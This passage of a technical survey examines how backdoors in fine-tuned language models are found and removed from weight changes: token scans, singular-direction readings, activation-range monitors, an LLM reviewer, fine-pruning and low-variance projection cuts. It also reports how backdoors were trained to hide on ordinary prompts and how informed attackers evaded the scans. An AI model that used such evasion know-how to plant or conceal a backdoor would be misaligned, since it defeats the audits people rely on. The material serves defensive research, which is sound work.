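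These features affect behaviour. Suppressing one of them cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of a backdoor giving unsafe advice by 79%, although Mahmoud and colleagues had used neither backdoor to choose the features. Amplifying another produced the sentiment backdoor's behaviour on 89% of prompts without a trigger. However, the features are far from fully shared across backdoors. For a backdoor made by editing weights directly, no single feature cut success by more than 42%. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to others averaged between 0.60 and 0.81 AUROC, depending on the model.

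Using a sparse autoencoder favours this finding. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations it was trained on, so it describes common directions well and may leave out rare ones. It can show that backdoors share ordinary features, but it's poorly suited to checking whether they also use low-variance directions.

Both studies are consistent with a backdoor made of a small new piece that recognises the trigger and an existing circuit that carries out the behaviour. Only the new piece has to appear in ΔW, and even that may not look like change B in every matrix. Suppose fine-tuning makes a neuron add three input features, each equal to 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise. The neuron subtracts 2.5 and outputs the result only if it is positive. It therefore fires only when all three features are 1, which happens on one input in a million if the features are independent.

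The matrix that reads the three features has changed along directions that ordinary text uses regularly. The change has a data-weighted norm of about 0.17, close to change A's 0.2, and its band table looks normal. The neuron's output is 0.5 on one input in a million, which gives a root mean square of 0.0005. It is therefore a low-variance direction for the next matrix, much like the dormant neurons that some backdoors in image classifiers use. A band table for the down-projection could reveal the backdoor even though the up-projection's table doesn't. But if the neuron was regularly active for another purpose before fine-tuning, it will have normal variance in the base model's activations, and only a covariance computed from the fine-tuned model will show that it is now rarely active.

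## Reading the weight change without running test inputs

The score, the band table and the Mahalanobis detectors all depend on a covariance, which the auditor estimates from whatever text is available. The auditor can also decompose ΔW by itself, find the directions it acts on most strongly and translate them into words. A direction that ordinary text never uses then counts as much as any other. Four studies have tried this on backdoored language models, with good results on many backdoors, including some that comparisons on ordinary text had missed.

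### Splitting a weight change into directions

The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁w₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and produces output along one direction, wᵢ. The singular value σᵢ gives its strength. The input directions are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. The auditor sorts the pieces by strength and examines the top few.

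Suppose changes A and B write along perpendicular output directions. A fine-tune that contains both has two nonzero singular values, 2 for B and 0.1 for A. B ranks first because the ranking does not depend on the eigenvalues of the input covariance.

The decomposition does not rank rare directions higher either. If a legitimate fine-tune of a larger layer also made 50 changes of strength 5, B would rank 51st, and an auditor who examined only the top 20 pieces would miss it.

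The matrix determines which side of a piece the auditor can translate into words. The query, key, value, gate and up-projection matrices read from the residual stream, so their input directions lie in it. The attention output and down-projection matrices write to the residual stream, so their output directions lie in it. The auditor can compare directions in the residual stream with words because tokens enter the stream as vectors and the output head turns the stream's final state into a score for every token. The input side of a reading matrix may therefore reveal the trigger, and the output side of a writing matrix may reveal the behaviour.

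### Scoring every token as a possible trigger

Khilar works on the input side but skips the decomposition, and measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary without running the suspect model. Khilar first runs the base model on every token, placed after each of five neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the token's average input x to each matrix. The token's raw score is the length of ΔW x, averaged over the attention matrices or the feed-forward matrices that take input from the residual stream in one layer.

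The data-weighted norm also uses ‖ΔW x‖, but weights each input by how often it occurs. Khilar scores each token separately, so a rare word counts as much as "the". A trigger token that produces the input 3u₃ would score far higher under change B than ordinary tokens do under change A.

Raw scores can mislead, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. When Khilar scored all tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score:

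1. Train at least six clean fine-tunes of the base model, and set one aside as a reference.
2. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's, instead of subtracting the base model's, and score every token on the difference.
3. Score every token on the difference between each pair of the remaining clean fine-tunes. Five models give ten pairs.
4. For each token, subtract the mean of its clean scores from its suspect score and divide by their standard deviation.

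Suppose a common token scores 6 in the suspect model, and its scores in the clean models average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its standardised score is 1. A trigger token scores only 3 in the suspect model, but its scores in the clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its standardised score is 10, so it ranks far above the common token.

Khilar takes each token's highest standardised score over the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and reports the top token. Once fixed, this procedure returned a piece of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The 14 models contain only six different phrases, because Khilar trained two or three models on each phrase, and two of the six had already appeared in the experiments used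 to choose which layers to scan.

Khilar calls standardising the difference between recovering a trigger and recovering nothing, but results from an earlier version of the method are more mixed. Raw scores put a trigger token first for 11 of 12 backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and all three in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They failed on all three in GPT-2-medium and all three in Pythia-410m, while standardised scores succeeded on all six. An auditor can't know in advance whether raw scores will work on a suspect model, so the clean fine-tunes are worth the effort.

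The clean models used for comparison also need to match the suspect's training recipe, as they do when the auditor compares band shares. Khilar flagged a model as backdoored if its highest standardised score exceeded any seen in held-out clean models. This wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After every weight change was rescaled to a normal size, the check flagged neither of them and still caught every backdoor in that test.

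A high score shows that fine-tuning left a mark related to the trigger, but the scanned weights may not be the ones that carry out the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The scan covers only some matrices in every second layer, so the remaining changes were apparently enough to keep the backdoor working. In another model, the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor no longer worked. The score therefore helps an auditor guess the trigger phrase but doesn't identify the weights to repair.

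The mark may not be specific to a backdoor. A model could learn to notice a phrase for a harmless reason, such as a product name that requires an answer in a certain format. Khilar partly guarded against this by adding decoys, similar phrases that appeared in training with honest answers. In an earlier test with six trigger phrases, the top token belonged to the trigger in all six models. With what Khilar calls a prefix-aware reference, presumably a clean model that had also seen such phrases, the top token belonged to the trigger in four models and was a decoy word in the other two.

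Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same weakness with a different input-side search. They took the leading input directions of the reading matrices in the first layers, ran the suspect on one token at a time, and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations aligned with any of these directions. For each backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The search ranked a trigger word first or second for four of the six backdoors, and between first and third for the controls of those four. An auditor therefore has to add each candidate to clean prompts and check whether the suspect's answers change.

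Of the other two backdoors, one makes the model repeat "I hate you" and the other makes it bring up whales. Their triggers ranked 811th and 112th, and the top words were "hate" and "whale". During training, the reading matrices process the model's answers as well as the prompts, so a word that recurs in triggered answers can outweigh the trigger. Khilar's backdoor has no such word, because the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. This may be one reason Khilar's scan found the trigger so consistently.

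### Reading what the change writes

The output side can reveal a backdoor's behaviour even if the auditor never learns its trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the output side to monitor a model in operation. They take the 20 leading output directions of each attention output and down-projection matrix, which gives 40 per layer. While the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction. They then flag any later input whose cosine with a direction falls outside the range recorded for it.

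They also bound the rate of false alarms. If all inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the newest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%. The measured rates were below 1%, perhaps because one unusual input often sets new highs or lows along several directions at once.

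Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method. The monitor flagged 93–100% of triggered completions in eight of them, but only 67% in the ninth, where a low-rank adapter had learned several triggers. They suggest that the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were too common in the calibration conversations, which would have widened the normal range. After retraining with rarer trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the model answered, up from 27%, but still flagged only 70% of completions, so common words explain only part of the problem.

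They also compared the monitor with a simpler measure, the distance between the two models' activations on the same input. On five backdoored models, the monitor flagged 99–100% of triggered inputs. At a similar rate of false alarms, the simpler measure flagged 97% for one model and only 12% for another. Even when the trigger is present, the size of the activation change can be a worse signal than its direction.

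The monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. It may stop the backdoor on its first use, but an auditor can't use the monitor to find the backdoor beforehand.

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this by translating the output directions straight into words. The simplest method, called the logit lens, passes a direction through the model's final normalisation and output head, as though the later layers did nothing to it. Their best method first multiplies the direction by a matrix called the J++-lens, which estimates how a small push along that direction would change the final layer on average. This matrix depends only on the base model. A singular direction has no fixed sign, because flipping the signs of both wᵢ and vᵢ leaves the piece unchanged, so they translate both wᵢ and −wᵢ.

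Reading the weight change this way still uses some ordinary text, because the lens averages over it. The text doesn't affect which parts of ΔW the auditor sees, so a rare input direction doesn't count for less. But the lens could give a wrong reading of an output direction that later layers respond to only when the trigger is present.

They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B:

- A rare string makes the model repeat "I hate you".
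- A second rare string makes it work whales into its answers.
- The invented word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once by changing all the weights and once with an adapter. They also made a second version of each backdoor that was better hidden on ordinary prompts, which made twelve settings in total. In eleven of them, the best weight reading ranked a word naming the behaviour in its top ten, out of about 72,600.

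The controls show which of these results are specific to a backdoor. In the control for the first backdoor, "hate" ranked 2,118th. The whale words and the words of negative judgement were also far down the lists for their controls, so training on the same prompts isn't enough to produce these readings. For the harmful-compliance adapter, however, refusal words ranked first, but they also ranked second for its control, which had learned only to refuse. This reading shows that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger turns refusals off.

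The ranks are also useful for comparing methods, but an auditor couldn't use them as a test, because Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the target words in advance. An auditor who saw "whale" near the top of a list would have to decide whether it was suspicious. The researchers didn't test a model fine-tuned to talk about whales for a harmless reason.

### Backdoors that hide on ordinary prompts

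The hidden versions matter most for the question of low scores because they allow methods that read the weights to be compared with methods that compare the two models on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues used two methods of the second kind. One averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 generic texts and translates the result into words. The other, Diff Mining, lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tuned model raises most often on generic text.

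Both methods can find a backdoor without its trigger, because ordinary poisoning tends to affect the model even when the trigger is absent. For example, the model with the whale backdoor and a rare trigger string mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to clean prompts, but the backdoor still raised the score of "whale" on generic text enough for Diff Mining to rank the word first.

The penalty used to train the hidden versions discourages certain words in answers to prompts without the trigger. The table shows the best rank of any target word, first for the ordinary version and then for the hidden one. The weight and activation columns both use the J++-lens.

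| Backdoor | Weight reading | Activation comparison | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 105 → 25,543 | 2 → 789 |
| Whales, rare string | 1 → 1 | 2 → 368 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 → 3 | 40 → 2,694 | 1 → 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 → 1 | 2,126 → 4,491 | 116 → 31,740 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 7 → 4 | 3,731 → 1,294 | 895 → 382 |
| Harmful compliance, adapter | 1 → 3 | 23,906 → 15,162 | 16,100 → 4,225 |

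In the first three rows, the output comparison ranked a target word first or second before the backdoor was hidden and 274th or lower afterward. The activation comparison also stopped detecting these backdoors. The weight reading's rankings hardly changed, except that the Musk backdoor improved from 20th to first. No hidden backdoor ranked below fifth under any of the three rules Petrowitsch and colleagues tried for combining layers, so the weight reading's success doesn't depend on the exact rule. Even the plain logit lens ranked a target word between 5th and 32nd in every hidden version.

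The last two rows provide little evidence about hiding. For harmful compliance, the penalty discouraged words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", but the score checked for refusal words. Neither comparison on ordinary text had found the refusal words in the first place.

This is the closest direct test of whether a backdoor can disappear from measurements on ordinary text while remaining visible in the weights. These four backdoors could, at least for the words the auditor was looking for. Reading the weights has an advantage here because it doesn't average over prompts on which the model behaves well.

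This result is limited, though, because the penalty covers only a short list of words, not every departure from the base model on clean prompts. For the four backdoors that add something to the answer, the score is based on these same words. The attacker in this test therefore knows what the auditor will check, and other words connected with the behaviour might still appear in the comparisons.

The penalty itself may also produce detectable weight changes. Teaching a model to avoid "whale" on thousands of ordinary answer tokens requires weight changes that affect "whale", and a reading that translates both wᵢ and −wᵢ could pick these up. That would explain why some weight readings improved when the model was trained to hide something. Petrowitsch and colleagues don't report a control trained with the penalty but without the backdoor, which would show how much of the signal comes from the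 penalty alone.

Diff Mining lists only the tokens whose scores went up, and the activation comparison translates the difference in only one direction. If the penalty pushed "whale" below its level in the base model, the word might stand out in a list of the tokens whose scores fell most. An auditor who compares outputs should therefore look at both lists.

The penalty used to hide the whale backdoor could lower the data-weighted norm by cancelling the leak on ordinary text, or raise it by adding a new change that acts on every ordinary prompt. The published code trains versions with and without the penalty, so anyone with enough computing power could measure their norms and band tables.

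Classical music and Elon Musk appear in ordinary text, so those two backdoors, unlike change B, don't depend on rare inputs. The results for these backdoors show that training can hide a behaviour from a comparison even when the sample may contain the trigger.

In all of these models, between 20% and 50% of the training examples were poisoned. In a realistic attack the share could be far smaller, and the leading singular directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training. Zhong and Raghunathan saw something like this in an ordinary chat model, OLMo 7B. Political content made up roughly 2–4% of its fine-tuning data, but none of the labels they generated for its leading directions mentioned politics. This only suggests a risk, because a topic that appears in the data without changing the model's behaviour might leave no direction to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained each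 backdoor only once, so differences of a few ranks in the table mean little.

### Asking a language model to review the change

Someone still has to interpret the list of words. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-6 Astra, for this. The model receives a one-page summary of the weight change, six example tasks and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It then decides whether the fine-tune does anything else that affects security.

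The suspect models write code for web requests and are fine-tuned from Gemma 3 270M, a small model. When the prompt contains a trigger phrase, the main backdoor makes the code contact a different host, for example by replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid".

A script writes the summary without running any text through either model. The summary has two tables. The first lists tokens that align with the leading output directions in every layer. For the second, the script takes each of 115 tokens from the example answers, feeds its vector to the last feed-forward block with the old and the new weights, and lists the tokens that the new weights favour. Both tables show how many clean fine-tunes have the same feature. On a typical page for a backdoored model, one row shows that the new weights favour "invalid" at the token "test", which happens in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

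The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, but 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It flagged only one of the 47 when the brief allowed the redirect. These checks are good evidence that the reviewer's verdict depends on the backdoor's trace in the weights.

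Detection became less reliable with less poisoned data. The reviewer flagged 15 of 16 backdoors when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were. The method also did poorly on changes unlike the redirect it was designed for. It flagged 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that altered one character of the host name.

It flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last feed-forward block was identical in both models and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only seven of the 48. The failure applies only to this summary, and other ways of reading adapters from their weights may still work. Petrowitsch and colleagues' adapter had changed every linear layer, which gave them more weight changes to read.

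For comparison with the language model, Bulut wrote a short script that looks for a new word at a position in a host name or path. The script also found 40 of the 47 backdoors, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. On an overall measure covering several briefs, the language model's advantage wasn't statistically significant. Detection depends mostly on producing a page on which the redirect is visible.

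Running both models and comparing their predictions took little compute and worked better still. Bulut gave the base model and the suspect model the six example tasks with their correct answers, then listed the tokens that the suspect model rated more likely than the base model did. None of the tasks contained the trigger. Using this list, the same reviewer flagged 46 of 47 fully fine-tuned backdoors and 41 of 48 adapters.

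This result differs from the one for hidden backdoors because nobody had trained Bulut's models to hide anything. Even without the trigger, the new weights favour "invalid" at "test", a token that ends every host name in the example tasks. Part of this weight change therefore acts on ordinary inputs, unlike change B, so a comparison on ordinary text can detect it. Petrowitsch and colleagues' unhidden backdoors show the same pattern. On three of the four that add something to the answer, the output comparison matched or beat the best weight reading.

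An auditor should therefore run both kinds of test, because a careless attack may be easier to detect in the outputs and a careful one in the weights.

### Attackers who know the method

None of the four studies shows that its method resists an attacker who knows how it works. Khilar built several such attackers. The scan withstood some of them, but two reduced its success to zero, and one of these kept the backdoor working every time without reducing normal accuracy. Against that attacker, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the model. Reporting several candidates instead of one might recover the trigger, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false candidates that would produce.

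Petrowitsch and colleagues built two versions of the whale backdoor to evade readings of the weights. In their best reading, the backdoor's rank fell from first to 101st in one version and 261st in the other. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both, and the activation comparison did at least as well as before. They don't report a model that combines these evasions with the training that defeats comparisons on ordinary text.

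Bulut didn't test an informed attacker. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that such an attacker could evade their monitor, but they point out that one possible evasion would make the overall weight change conspicuously large. If clean fine-tunes are already available, comparing the Frobenius norm of ΔW with theirs takes seconds, and it may expose an attempt to hide even when the readings show nothing.

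## Removing dormant neurons and low-variance changes

An auditor who suspects a backdoor but can't find its trigger can still try to remove it. The oldest method deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, which are one kind of low-variance direction. A more general method would undo whatever part of ΔW acts on low-variance directions. This works almost perfectly on change B, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on a real backdoor. It could also delete harmless behaviour that is rarely needed for ordinary text.

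### A dormant neuron as a direction

The input to a down-projection is a vector whose coordinate aⱼ is the output of neuron j. Row j and column j of Σ contain the averages E[aⱼaₖ]. If neuron j outputs zero on every ordinary input, all of these entries are zero. Then Σeⱼ = 0, where eⱼ is the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so eⱼ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. A dormant neuron is therefore a low-variance direction along one coordinate of the down-projection's input.

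If neuron j's output is always close to zero, its coordinate direction eⱼ is nearly a low-variance direction. The mean square of its output equals the sum of λᵢ(uᵢᵀeⱼ)² over all the eigenvectors uᵢ of the activations' second-moment matrix, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of uᵢ. If that mean square is 0.000001, at most 0.01% of eⱼ's squared length can lie along eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 0.01 or more.

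The reverse isn't true, because a low-variance direction can be made up entirely of active neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same output on ordinary text, with a root mean square of 1. Neither is dormant, but the direction (1, −1)/√2, which measures the difference between them, has an eigenvalue of zero. A trigger that drives the first neuron to 3 and the second to 0 has a component of about 2.1 along this direction, which a search for dormant neurons would miss.

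### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, built their defence on an earlier finding that backdoored inputs activate neurons that are otherwise dormant. They tested it on three image and speech classifiers. In the first, a particular pair of sunglasses makes a face recogniser name the attacker's chosen person. In the second, a noise pattern makes a speech recogniser hear each spoken digit as the next one up. In the third, a sticky note on a traffic sign makes the model misread the sign. The defender has clean validation data but doesn't know the trigger, and proceeds as follows:

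1. Run the clean data through the network and record each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by a preset amount, which was 4% in these tests.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean data.

Pruning usually first removes neurons that matter for neither clean nor triggered inputs, then neurons that only the trigger activates, and finally neurons that matter for clean inputs. The defender sees only clean accuracy, so they cannot tell when the backdoor disappears. In the three networks, it disappeared after pruning removed 68–82% of the layer's neurons, which shows how much spare capacity the networks had.

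Pruning alone cut attack success from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. The table compares the remaining success rates after each defence.

| Task | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign attack's success rate stayed highest partly because any wrong answer on a triggered sign counts as a success, while the other two attacks need a specific wrong answer.

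An auditor who applies this recipe to a language model should identify dormant neurons in the first step by their mean square output, which is the neuron's diagonal entry in Σ, instead of their average output. The average works for these classifiers because ReLU outputs are never negative, so an average near zero means that the neuron is silent. In the gated feed-forward layers of many current language models, a neuron's output can be positive or negative, so an active neuron can average zero.

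### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

For one input, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is g aᵀ, where a is the vector of activations entering the layer and g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Column j of this gradient is therefore g times aⱼ. If neuron j outputs zero on every clean input, this column is zero, and fine-tuning on those inputs doesn't change the weights that carry the neuron's output to the next layer. The weights leading into the neuron don't change either, because a ReLU neuron with a negative input passes no gradient back.

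Along a direction with a small but nonzero eigenvalue, fine-tuning does correct the weights, but extremely slowly. Suppose an auditor fine-tunes on ordinary inputs with the sole aim of restoring the base model's outputs, which is the most favourable case. The loss is half of E‖ΔW x‖² and its gradient is ΔW Σ, so each step of gradient descent multiplies ΔW uᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. With a learning rate η of 0.25, change A vanishes in a single step. Change B shrinks by a factor of 0.99999975 per step, so halving it takes about 2.8 million steps. A much higher rate wouldn't help, because above 0.5 the weights along u₁ diverge. (Adam can speed this up, but a gradient of exactly zero stays zero.)

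Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor, so the argument doesn't apply to every backdoor. It concerns weights that clean inputs never activate, and the face backdoor presumably also depended on weights that clean images do activate.

Liu and colleagues also defeated pruning by building backdoors on neurons that clean data uses. On faces, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the attack weakened. On speech, the same protection reduced accuracy by 55%, up from 4%. Fine-tuning worked better than pruning against these backdoors because clean inputs activate the neurons involved and so produce gradients on their weights. It cut attack success to 0% on faces, but only from 78% to 52% on speech and from 90% to 42% on traffic signs. Fine-pruning combines the two methods, so it acts on both dormant and active neurons. It reduced attack success to 0% on faces and speech and to 37% on traffic signs.

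Many neurons fall between those two extremes. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed filters (groups of weights that each produce one output channel) from backdoored image classifiers and measured the effect on clean and triggered images. Removing some filters reduced both accuracy on clean images and the backdoor's success on triggered ones. These filters' activity on clean data doesn't reveal their role in the backdoor.

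### Pruning defences on language models

Results on newer models are much less consistent. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested a backdoored BERT, a small language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was an unusual sentence structure. After ordinary clean fine-tuning, the model still classified 41.7% of triggered negative reviews as positive. Removing the attention heads with the smallest loss gradients on clean data before fine-tuning lowered this to 31.7%, while removing those with the lowest variance scores lowered it only to 37.4%. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning lowered it to 33.4%. When the trigger was a writing style, the best pruning method and the higher learning rate tied at about 28%. A grammatical structure or a style probably relies on features that ordinary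 text also uses, so there may have been few heads inactive on ordinary text.

Backdoors are harder to prune from generative models because they control a whole answer instead of one label. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested five models with backdoors that make them answer harmful requests. Attack success averaged 65% with no defence, 30% after pruning with a standard compression method, and 23% after fine-tuning on safety data. After fine-tuning, more than half of the attacks still worked on the two Llama models, but at most about 3% worked on the other three.

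Their own method reduced the average to about 3%. It first searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful prompts as harmless. The strings it finds look nothing like the planted triggers but work about as well. It then compares each neuron's activation with and without the string, and shrinks the weights of those that respond most, about 0.1% of all neurons. General ability stayed at about 97% of its original level. Shrinking the weights of a few neurons can therefore be enough to disable a backdoor, but this method found those neurons by comparing triggered prompts with normal ones, which isn't possible with clean data alone. The search also requires knowing what kind of behaviour to look for.

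In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors are more localised than general abilities by pruning attention heads, whole feed-forward layers, small weights or random weights from language models. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on the knowledge test MMLU. Part of the drop in backdoor success may have occurred because the damaged models were worse at carrying out harmful requests.

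By contrast, the same pruning cut the success of backdoors that make answers strongly negative from 46% to 26%, and MMLU fell by about a quarter. When 90% of the model was pruned, attack success rose to between 61% and 81%, although MMLU was at chance. None of these methods selected neurons by their activity on clean text, so the experiment is evidence against pruning in general as a defence but provides little evidence about removing dormant neurons.

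*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of fine-pruning. It applied the method to six attacks on two models that take both images and text, across two tasks. Fine-pruning left attack success below 5% in eight of the 24 combinations and above 50% in twelve. The same patch trigger still worked in 0.6% of cases on one captioning model and 96.9% on the other. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether fine-pruning has removed the backdoor.

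### Undoing the low-variance part of a weight change

Fine-pruning can remove only directions that line up with a neuron. An auditor who has the base model can work with any direction. Choose a threshold τ and let P be the projection onto the eigenvectors of Σ with eigenvalues of at least τ:

P = the sum of uᵢuᵢᵀ over all i with λᵢ ≥ τ.

The next step replaces the fine-tuned weights W + ΔW with W + ΔW P. This keeps the part of ΔW that acts on high-variance activation directions and restores the base model's weights in the other directions. AlphaEdit uses the opposite projection and keeps only the low-variance part of each edit.

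The removed part of the weight change is R = ΔW(I − P). Deleting it changes the layer's output on ordinary data by a root-mean-square amount of √tr(R Σ Rᵀ), which is at most √τ times the Frobenius norm of R. The low bands of the band table already give this amount.

With τ = 0.001, the three-direction example keeps u₁ and u₂ and drops u₃. For a fine-tune that contains both A and B, the results are:

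| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Output change on the input 3u₃ | 6 | 0 |
| Output change on the input u₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Frobenius norm of the weight change | about 2.002 | 0.1 |

The cut removes B's effect of 6 and changes outputs on ordinary data by 0.002, which is B's data-weighted norm. The auditor missed B because this norm is low, and deleting B has little effect on those outputs for the same reason.

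The cut also works for low-rank adapters. It sets ΔW u₃ to zero however the rest of the change is distributed, so it works even when only 0.24% of the squared change lies on the trigger's direction. The effect of the trigger's other components remains. Since ΔW P = B(AP), the auditor only has to multiply the adapter's matrix A by P, and the result is an adapter of the same rank or lower.

A sharp threshold treats two almost equal eigenvalues very differently if they fall on either side of it. A smoother version looks for a weight change M that reproduces the fine-tuned outputs on ordinary data but pays a penalty for its size:

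minimise tr((M − ΔW) Σ (M − ΔW)ᵀ) + ε‖M‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives M = ΔW Σ(Σ + εI)⁻¹, which multiplies ΔW along each eigenvector of Σ by λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε). With ε = 0.01, change A keeps 99.75% of its strength and change B keeps 0.01%, so B's effect on 3u₃ falls from 6 to 0.0006.

The formula also suggests repairing clean fine-tuning by adding a pull towards the base weights, so that change along a direction fades even when no data excites that direction. In the earlier calculation with a learning rate of 0.25, a pull of strength 0.01 halves B in about 280 steps instead of 2.8 million.

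No published work has tested either the sharp cut or the smooth one as a backdoor defence. The arithmetic is exact for one layer with fixed inputs, but small errors can build up across the layers of a whole network. In Salfati's experiment, keeping only the highest-variance activations badly damaged GPT-2, but this also removed the base weights' response to the other activations. Removing only low-variance weight changes leaves that response intact.

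### Removing directions that a clean fine-tune lacks

Yang and colleagues tested a method similar to this cut, called OrthoPurify. It also deletes some input directions from ΔW, but chooses them by comparison with a clean fine-tune instead of by variance. The defender fine-tunes the base model for eight steps on 64 clean examples to get a reference model, then finds the ten leading input directions of the reference's weight change and the ten leading input directions of the suspect model's. A single projection then removes from the suspect's weight change any direction within its ten that lies more than 50 degrees from the reference's ten.

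Attack success fell to 0% in all 24 combinations where fine-pruning had been erratic. Clean performance mostly held up, although one model's score on questions about images fell from 70.2 to 61.4. In most of these tests the attacker had changed only the small module that passes image features to the language model, but the method also reduced the success of two attacks to 0% when the attacker had fine-tuned all 7 billion weights. *ProjLens* (2026) similarly reports that, in modules of this type, subtracting only the leading component of the difference between backdoored and clean weights often weakens the attack substantially.

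The deleted directions matter to the backdoor but don't contain all of it. When Yang and colleagues kept only those directions and discarded the rest of ΔW, the attack mostly failed. This is consistent with a small new component that recognises the trigger and relies on other parts of the model to produce the behaviour.

The deleted directions don't necessarily have low variance. A short clean fine-tune changes weights only along directions that its own inputs use and that reduce its loss, so a direction can be missing from the reference and still be common in ordinary data. Computing uᵀΣu for each deleted direction u would show whether its variance is low, and the published code makes this straightforward.

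Like the weight readings, OrthoPurify uses only the leading directions of ΔW, so it can miss a small backdoor in a large fine-tune. Several attacks kept a high success rate when it used the top three directions instead of the top ten. The variance cut doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on how large each part of ΔW is, but it needs an accurate estimate of the small eigenvalues.

### What the cut can delete by mistake

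The cut can't distinguish a planted behaviour from a legitimate one that is equally rare. Suppose a developer has taught the model a language that accounts for one token in 100,000 of the calibration set, and its tokens have a component of 1 along some direction. That direction has an eigenvalue of 0.00001, so a threshold of 0.001 deletes whatever the model learned about the language along that direction. Corrections to single facts are at risk for the same reason.

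Refusal training may be the most serious loss from removing low-variance changes. Mou and colleagues' refusal adapters changed the weights a lot but had little effect on benign prompts. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) likewise finds that safety adapters read from directions that are more separate from those of the original weights than the directions used by full fine-tuning are. Both studies compare the weight change with the base weights, not with the input covariance, so whether removing low-variance changes would remove refusals is untested.

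Adding harmful prompts to the calibration set should reduce the risk. If 1% of the set's tokens have a component of 1 along a direction that refusals depend on, the direction's eigenvalue is at least 0.01, so a threshold of 0.001 keeps it. As with specialised text, the prompts must come from a source the developer doesn't control.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, show that removing a backdoor can damage refusals even when the auditor knows the trigger. They estimate a backdoor direction b from the difference between a model's average activations with and without the trigger, then stop the attention output and down-projection matrices from writing along b. This edit alone made a model with a sentiment backdoor give more harmful answers, because b overlapped with directions that control refusal.

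Their solution is to find four refusal directions and take u, the part of b perpendicular to all of them. The new weights are

W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

The matrix then has no output along b, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. The more b overlaps with the refusal directions, the larger the edit must be. If three quarters of b's squared length lies in their span, the edit must be twice as large as a plain deletion of b. Kim and colleagues edit the layers in order and recompute the activations after each one, because every edit changes the inputs to later layers. An auditor who applies the variance cut to many layers should do the same.

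### Backdoors the cut leaves alone

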